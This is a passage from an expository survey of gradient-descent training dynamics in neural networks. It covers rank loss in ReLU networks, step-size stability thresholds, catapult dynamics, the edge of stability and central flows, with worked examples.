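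These theorems apply only to layers with a single unit. Experiments with 25 × 25 weight matrices and up to eight layers suggest that the same exponential growth can occur in wider networks, at least for some initialisations. Shamir stresses that the results do not rule out efficient training of deep linear networks in general. Wider layers, a different initialisation, adaptive step sizes or added noise might avoid the problem.

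### ReLU networks that lose rank on whole regions

In a ReLU network, the rank-deficient set can have positive measure. Chen and Moore mention the case where every unit of some layer receives a negative input on every example. Small changes to the weights then leave the layer inactive, so J is rank-deficient throughout an open region. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's theorem doesn't show that gradient descent avoids this region, because it covers only sets of measure zero.

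A random start can land in such a region with high probability. A network with 10 hidden ReLU units, no biases and one output, trained on 1,000 orthogonal inputs with 1,000 coordinates each, has 10,010 parameters, about ten times the number of targets. With Gaussian weights, each unit is inactive on a given example with probability ½, so all ten are inactive with probability 1/1,024. That example's row of J is then zero. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 examples has a zero row is about 62 per cent.

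Training cannot restore the lost rank in this network. The gradient from each example changes a unit's weight vector only along that example's input, and the inputs are orthogonal. The other examples therefore never change how the units respond to the inactive example, so its output stays at zero. Unless its target is also zero, neither gradient flow nor gradient descent reaches zero loss. With 30 hidden units, the probability of starting this way falls to about one in a million, which agrees with the earlier theorems that wide ReLU networks usually start with full rank.

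Finite steps can also carry the parameters into a rank-deficient region that gradient flow would avoid. Let the output be max(w, 0), with target 1. J equals 1 for every positive w, and the flow converges to the exact fit from any positive start. Gradient descent with η = 1.5 is stable near the fit, where the sharpness is 1 and η must be below 2. But from w = 4 it jumps to −0.5, where J and the gradient are zero, and it stays there. Every start above 3 also jumps to a negative w and gets stuck.

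Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation restores full rank, but training may still be too slow to be practical. If the output is log(1 + e^(20w))/20, J is positive for every w. At w = −1 it is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the flow from there takes about 24 million units of time to reactivate the unit.

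## Step sizes at which gradient descent departs from gradient flow

The convergence proofs for gradient descent assume a step size η small enough that the loss falls at every step. Practitioners often use larger steps, and the loss then oscillates as it decreases to a low value. Whether such training can still reach zero loss depends on the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ. A full-rank Jacobian J does not bound this eigenvalue from above.

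### The stability limit

The Hessian at an interpolating solution is JᵀJ, so each gradient descent step near the solution multiplies a small displacement along a direction with kernel eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ, as on a linear model. If the largest eigenvalue λ_max is above 2/η, gradient descent moves away from the solution from almost every nearby point. As with strict saddles, the starting points that still converge to it have measure zero for almost every step size.

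Apart from these exceptional starts, gradient descent can converge only to solutions with λ_max ≤ 2/η. At such a solution, each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the residual by at least 1 − 2σ²/λ_max, where σ² is the smallest eigenvalue, so the ratio of λ_max to σ² limits the final speed. If λ_max is 10,000 times σ², halving that part takes at least about 3,500 steps, whatever the step size.

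The step size η can be too large for any exact fit to be stable. In the three-parameter network with outputs ca and cb and both targets equal to 1, the exact fits (a, b, c) = (1/c, 1/c, c) have sharpness c² + 2/c². This is at least 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so gradient descent cannot settle at any of them when η is above 2/(2√2) ≈ 0.71.

### The output ab in discrete time

For the output ab with target 1, an earlier formula gives the residual r = ab − 1 after one step. The difference a² − b², which the flow conserves, changes by the rule

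a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

A finite step therefore reduces its magnitude whenever 0 < η|r| < √2. The exact fits (c, 1/c) have sharpness c² + 1/c², which is at least 2, so none of them is stable if η > 1.

Gradient flow started at (3, 0.4) ends at an exact fit with sharpness 9.06, where gradient descent is stable for step sizes η up to 0.22. The table shows the loss under gradient descent from the same starting point.

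| Step | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.060 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.49 | 9.8 |
| 5 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| 7 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.32 | 916 |
| 10 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | above 10⁶⁰ |

With η = 0.1, gradient descent ends almost where the flow does. With η = 0.3, the nearby fit is unstable, and the loss grows more than a hundredfold in five steps. The large residuals reduce a² − b² from 8.84 to 2.59, which brings the parameters close to (1.71, 0.58), an exact fit with sharpness 3.27, well below the stability limit of 2/η ≈ 6.67. With η = 0.45, the residuals grow too fast for the reduction in a² − b² to bring the parameters to a stable fit.

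### Exact thresholds for factorisation

Theorists have worked out this example almost completely, along with its extension to an output x·y, where x and y are vectors of parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that for target 1 and almost every start, gradient descent converges to an exact fit if

η ≤ min{1/3, 4/(‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² + 4)}.

Near a very unbalanced fit, where one vector is much longer than the other, this allows step sizes almost twice the stability limit of 2 divided by the sharpness. For the starting point (3, 0.4), it allows steps up to 0.304. Wang and colleagues also prove that ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² is at most 2/η at the end, so large steps lead to more balanced solutions. In one of their runs, x and y had ten coordinates each and initial lengths of 18 and 0.09, and the distance between them fell from 18.0 to 0.015.

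Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact threshold. With s = ‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² and target 1, it is

η\* = min{1, 8/(s + √(s² − 16(x₀·y₀ − 1)))}.

From almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to an exact fit if η < η\* and does not if η > η\*. For the starting point (3, 0.4), the threshold η\* is 0.441.

Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, gives a geometric proof for the output ab. For each δ between 0 and 2, the equation

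a² + b² − δab = (4 − δ²)/δ

describes an ellipse. The ellipses shrink as δ grows, and close in on the segment where a = b and a² ≤ 2. Every point off the segment lies on exactly one of them. If η < δ, a step from any point on the ellipse that is not stationary lands strictly inside it, so δ keeps increasing and the parameters cannot escape. The ellipse through (3, 0.4) has δ = 0.441, the same number as the threshold.

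The ellipses also show what happens when η is above 1 and no exact fit is stable. For η between 1 and 2, almost every start inside the ellipse with δ = η leads towards the segment a = b. Moon proves that for η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, the parameters approach a cycle of two points there, at which the product ab equals

[1 + η ± √((η − 1)(η + 3))]/(2η).

With η = 1.1, the product alternates between 1.246 and 0.663, and the loss between 0.030 and 0.057. On this cycle σ is never below 1.15, the parameters stay bounded and the target is attainable. Gradient flow would converge exponentially to zero loss from either point. In discrete time, a uniform lower bound on σ therefore does not guarantee convergence without a limit on the step size. When η exceeds √5 − 1, this cycle is unstable too. Moon proves the same convergence and cycling for a product of two vectors that must match a rank-one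 matrix. Such a change in long-run behaviour at a threshold is a *bifurcation*, the subject of *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

Just below the threshold η\*, gradient descent reaches zero loss, but where it ends is unpredictable. Liang and Montúfar consider starting points drawn at random from a tiny region around the boundary between convergence and divergence. However small the region is, the final sharpness can take any value from the smallest possible to 2/η. Exceptional starting points in the region lead to arbitrarily sharp solutions or to the saddle at the origin. This happens because a large step folds the parameter space. The step maps a region around the boundary onto a larger region, covering the larger region three times, so repeated steps separate neighbouring points.

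The boundary is smooth, apart from a set of measure zero, so the formula for η\* predicts whether training converges. It becomes fractal when the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights. Liang and Montúfar reduce this fractal boundary to a curve in the plane and estimate its dimension as 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. Near a fractal boundary, it is almost impossible to predict even whether training converges. However, the penalised loss has a positive minimum when the target is nonzero, so the fractal result does not concern zero loss.

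### Large steps at the start of training

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, asked what large steps do to a wide network. Their simplest model has the output f = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m, an earlier example of a wide network, with target 0. Its kernel is a single number λ, the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ², and each step changes f and λ by the exact rules

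f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f,

λ ← λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

If m is large, the terms divided by m hardly matter at first. For η below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial kernel, f shrinks to zero before λ changes noticeably, and training is lazy. For η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f grows for a number of steps proportional to log m, until f² is comparable with m. The second rule then lowers λ substantially, and once λ is below 2/η, f can converge to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the *catapult* phase. For η above 4/λ₀, the second rule raises λ instead, and the loss diverges.

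With m = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, an initial output of 1 and η = 1.5, the loss rises from 0.5 to 185 in five steps and then falls to zero. The kernel λ drops from 2 to about 0.12. With a single target, λ equals σ², so the flatter solution has a smaller σ, and near the end each step removes only about 18 per cent of the residual.

These results limit how far wide networks can be treated as nearly linear models. A linear model with the same kernel diverges at every step size above 2/λ₀. The wide network recovers however large m is, provided training lasts long enough for f² to reach the order of m. Lewkowycz and colleagues report the same three phases in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on random batches with squared loss. For ReLU networks, the largest usable step size was about 12/λ₀.

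### The edge of stability

The catapult occurs when the initial sharpness is too high for the step size. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed that training usually runs into the limit even from a flat start. They used the full training set at every step and tracked the sharpness. (They average the loss over the examples, which changes η and the sharpness but not their product.)

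One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared loss and a very small step size, the sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief early dip. They call this *progressive sharpening*. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, further each time. The loss spiked after about 215 steps, but training did not diverge. The loss then resumed its fall, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime is called the *edge of stability*.

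Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levelled off at 2/η in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, using both squared loss and cross-entropy. They found the same in a transformer trained on text, a deep linear network and standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum β, the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding limit, which is (2 + 2β)/η for the usual form of momentum. Kopitkov and Indelman had earlier seen the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel level off at 2/η.

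Keeping the step size below the stability limit of 2/sharpness can make training take many more steps. In a numerical approximation of gradient flow on a VGG image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent on this network closely follows the flow while it is stable, so a step size that never reaches the limit has to be below 0.0009. At that size, reaching 99 per cent training accuracy would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. Resetting the step size to the reciprocal of the current sharpness, a traditional recommendation, also did worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

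For many networks, though not for the deep linear network or the transformer, gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η. This agreement is much closer than the worst-case bound of Elkabetz and Cohen guarantees, and nobody has yet explained it. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the small-step proofs no longer apply.

The pattern has exceptions. In wide or shallow networks and on easy data, the sharpness rises only a little, so stable step sizes may be practical. This fits the theorems for very wide networks, in which the kernel hardly changes. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, when the network is confident about most examples. When training uses random batches, the sharpness need not settle at any particular value. The experiments also do not show whether the loss reaches exactly zero, since many of the runs stopped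 at 99 per cent accuracy.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation to the loss predicts that training beyond the limit diverges. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why it does not by keeping one more term. Let S(θ) be the sharpness and u the top eigenvector of the Hessian. If the parameters are displaced by x along u, the gradient is

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ).

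The second term produces the oscillation. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and each step also moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the sharpness. When the output is ab, the factor 1 − η²r² has this sharpness-lowering effect.

Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. In a simplified version of the argument, each step changes x and y by

x ← −(1 + ηy)x,

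y ← y + η(A − ½Bx²),

where A = −∇L·∇S is the rate of progressive sharpening and B = ‖∇S‖². While x is small, the sharpness rises past the limit. The oscillation then grows: with η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, x doubles in size about every 35 steps. Once x² exceeds 2A/B the sharpness falls, and when it is below the limit the oscillation dies down and the cycle can begin again.

Over longer periods, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove that it stays close to such a constrained path, but only for a number of steps of order 1/(η√A), and only if progressive sharpening continues along the path and a single eigenvalue is near 2/η. In practice, several eigenvalues usually reach 2/η one after another. The theorem also does not establish convergence. In experiments on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small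 transformer, the predicted loss and sharpness closely matched the measured ones.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle several unstable eigenvalues by averaging over the oscillations. With a single eigenvalue at the limit, x averages to zero but x² has a positive average v, so the averaged parameters follow

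dθ/dt = −∇L − ½v∇S.

The sharpness stays at 2/η only if v = 2A/B. This value removes the component of ∇L along ∇S, so the averaged path moves along the boundary of the region S ≤ 2/η. This path is called the *central flow*, and it is ordinary gradient flow when the sharpness is below 2/η. The loss never rises along the central flow, and the average loss of the oscillating iterates is v/η higher than the loss on it.

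Cohen and colleagues compared central flows with gradient descent on six architectures, including a residual network, a vision transformer and the sequence model Mamba, using part of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The parameters under gradient descent generally stayed close to those under the central flow, while their distance from ordinary gradient flow grew. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations along each unstable direction. Agreement was worse for large steps, for ReLU networks and often for cross-entropy. The derivation is not a proof, and it does not cover random batches or momentum.

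Full rank does not guarantee zero loss under the central flow. The flow stops wherever −∇L points in the direction of ∇S at the boundary, which can happen at positive loss. In the example ab with η = 1.1 and a starting point of a = b = 0.8, the central flow increases both parameters until the sharpness reaches 2/η ≈ 1.82, at ab = 0.939. It stops there with a loss of 0.0018, although σ² is 1.88. Adding v/η to this loss gives a predicted average of 0.039, close to the true average of 0.043 over the two-point cycle.

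### When large steps still reach zero loss

If J has full rank at an exact fit and λ_max is below 2/η there, gradient descent started close enough to that fit converges to zero loss at a linear rate. For general networks, no comparable theorem gives conditions under which training with large steps gets that close.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues construct a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, as it often does in neural networks. They prove this for starting points in a large local region. They also note that gradient descent on matrix factorisation often ends with a sharpness much further below 2/η, as the run with η = 0.3 did.

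Both outcomes occur in a depth-three ReLU network that Liang and Montúfar trained with squared loss on two classes of CIFAR-10. From one fixed start, the final sharpness was close to 2/η for moderately large steps and changed smoothly with η. For still larger steps, it jumped between almost all values below 2/η. When they added weight decay and varied the start, the regions that led to the lowest loss, to worse solutions and to divergence formed fractal patterns. Training can diverge even from a flat start. In the experiments on central flows, very large steps sometimes made training diverge midway, which the central flow never does.

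If training stalls because every nearby route to lower loss is too sharp, reducing the step size can let it continue. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at the edge of stability, and the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new limit. In the example ab, lowering η from 1.1 to 0.9 raises the limit from 1.82 to 2.22. The exact fit at a = b = 1, which has sharpness 2, is then stable, and gradient descent leaves the cycle and converges to it.
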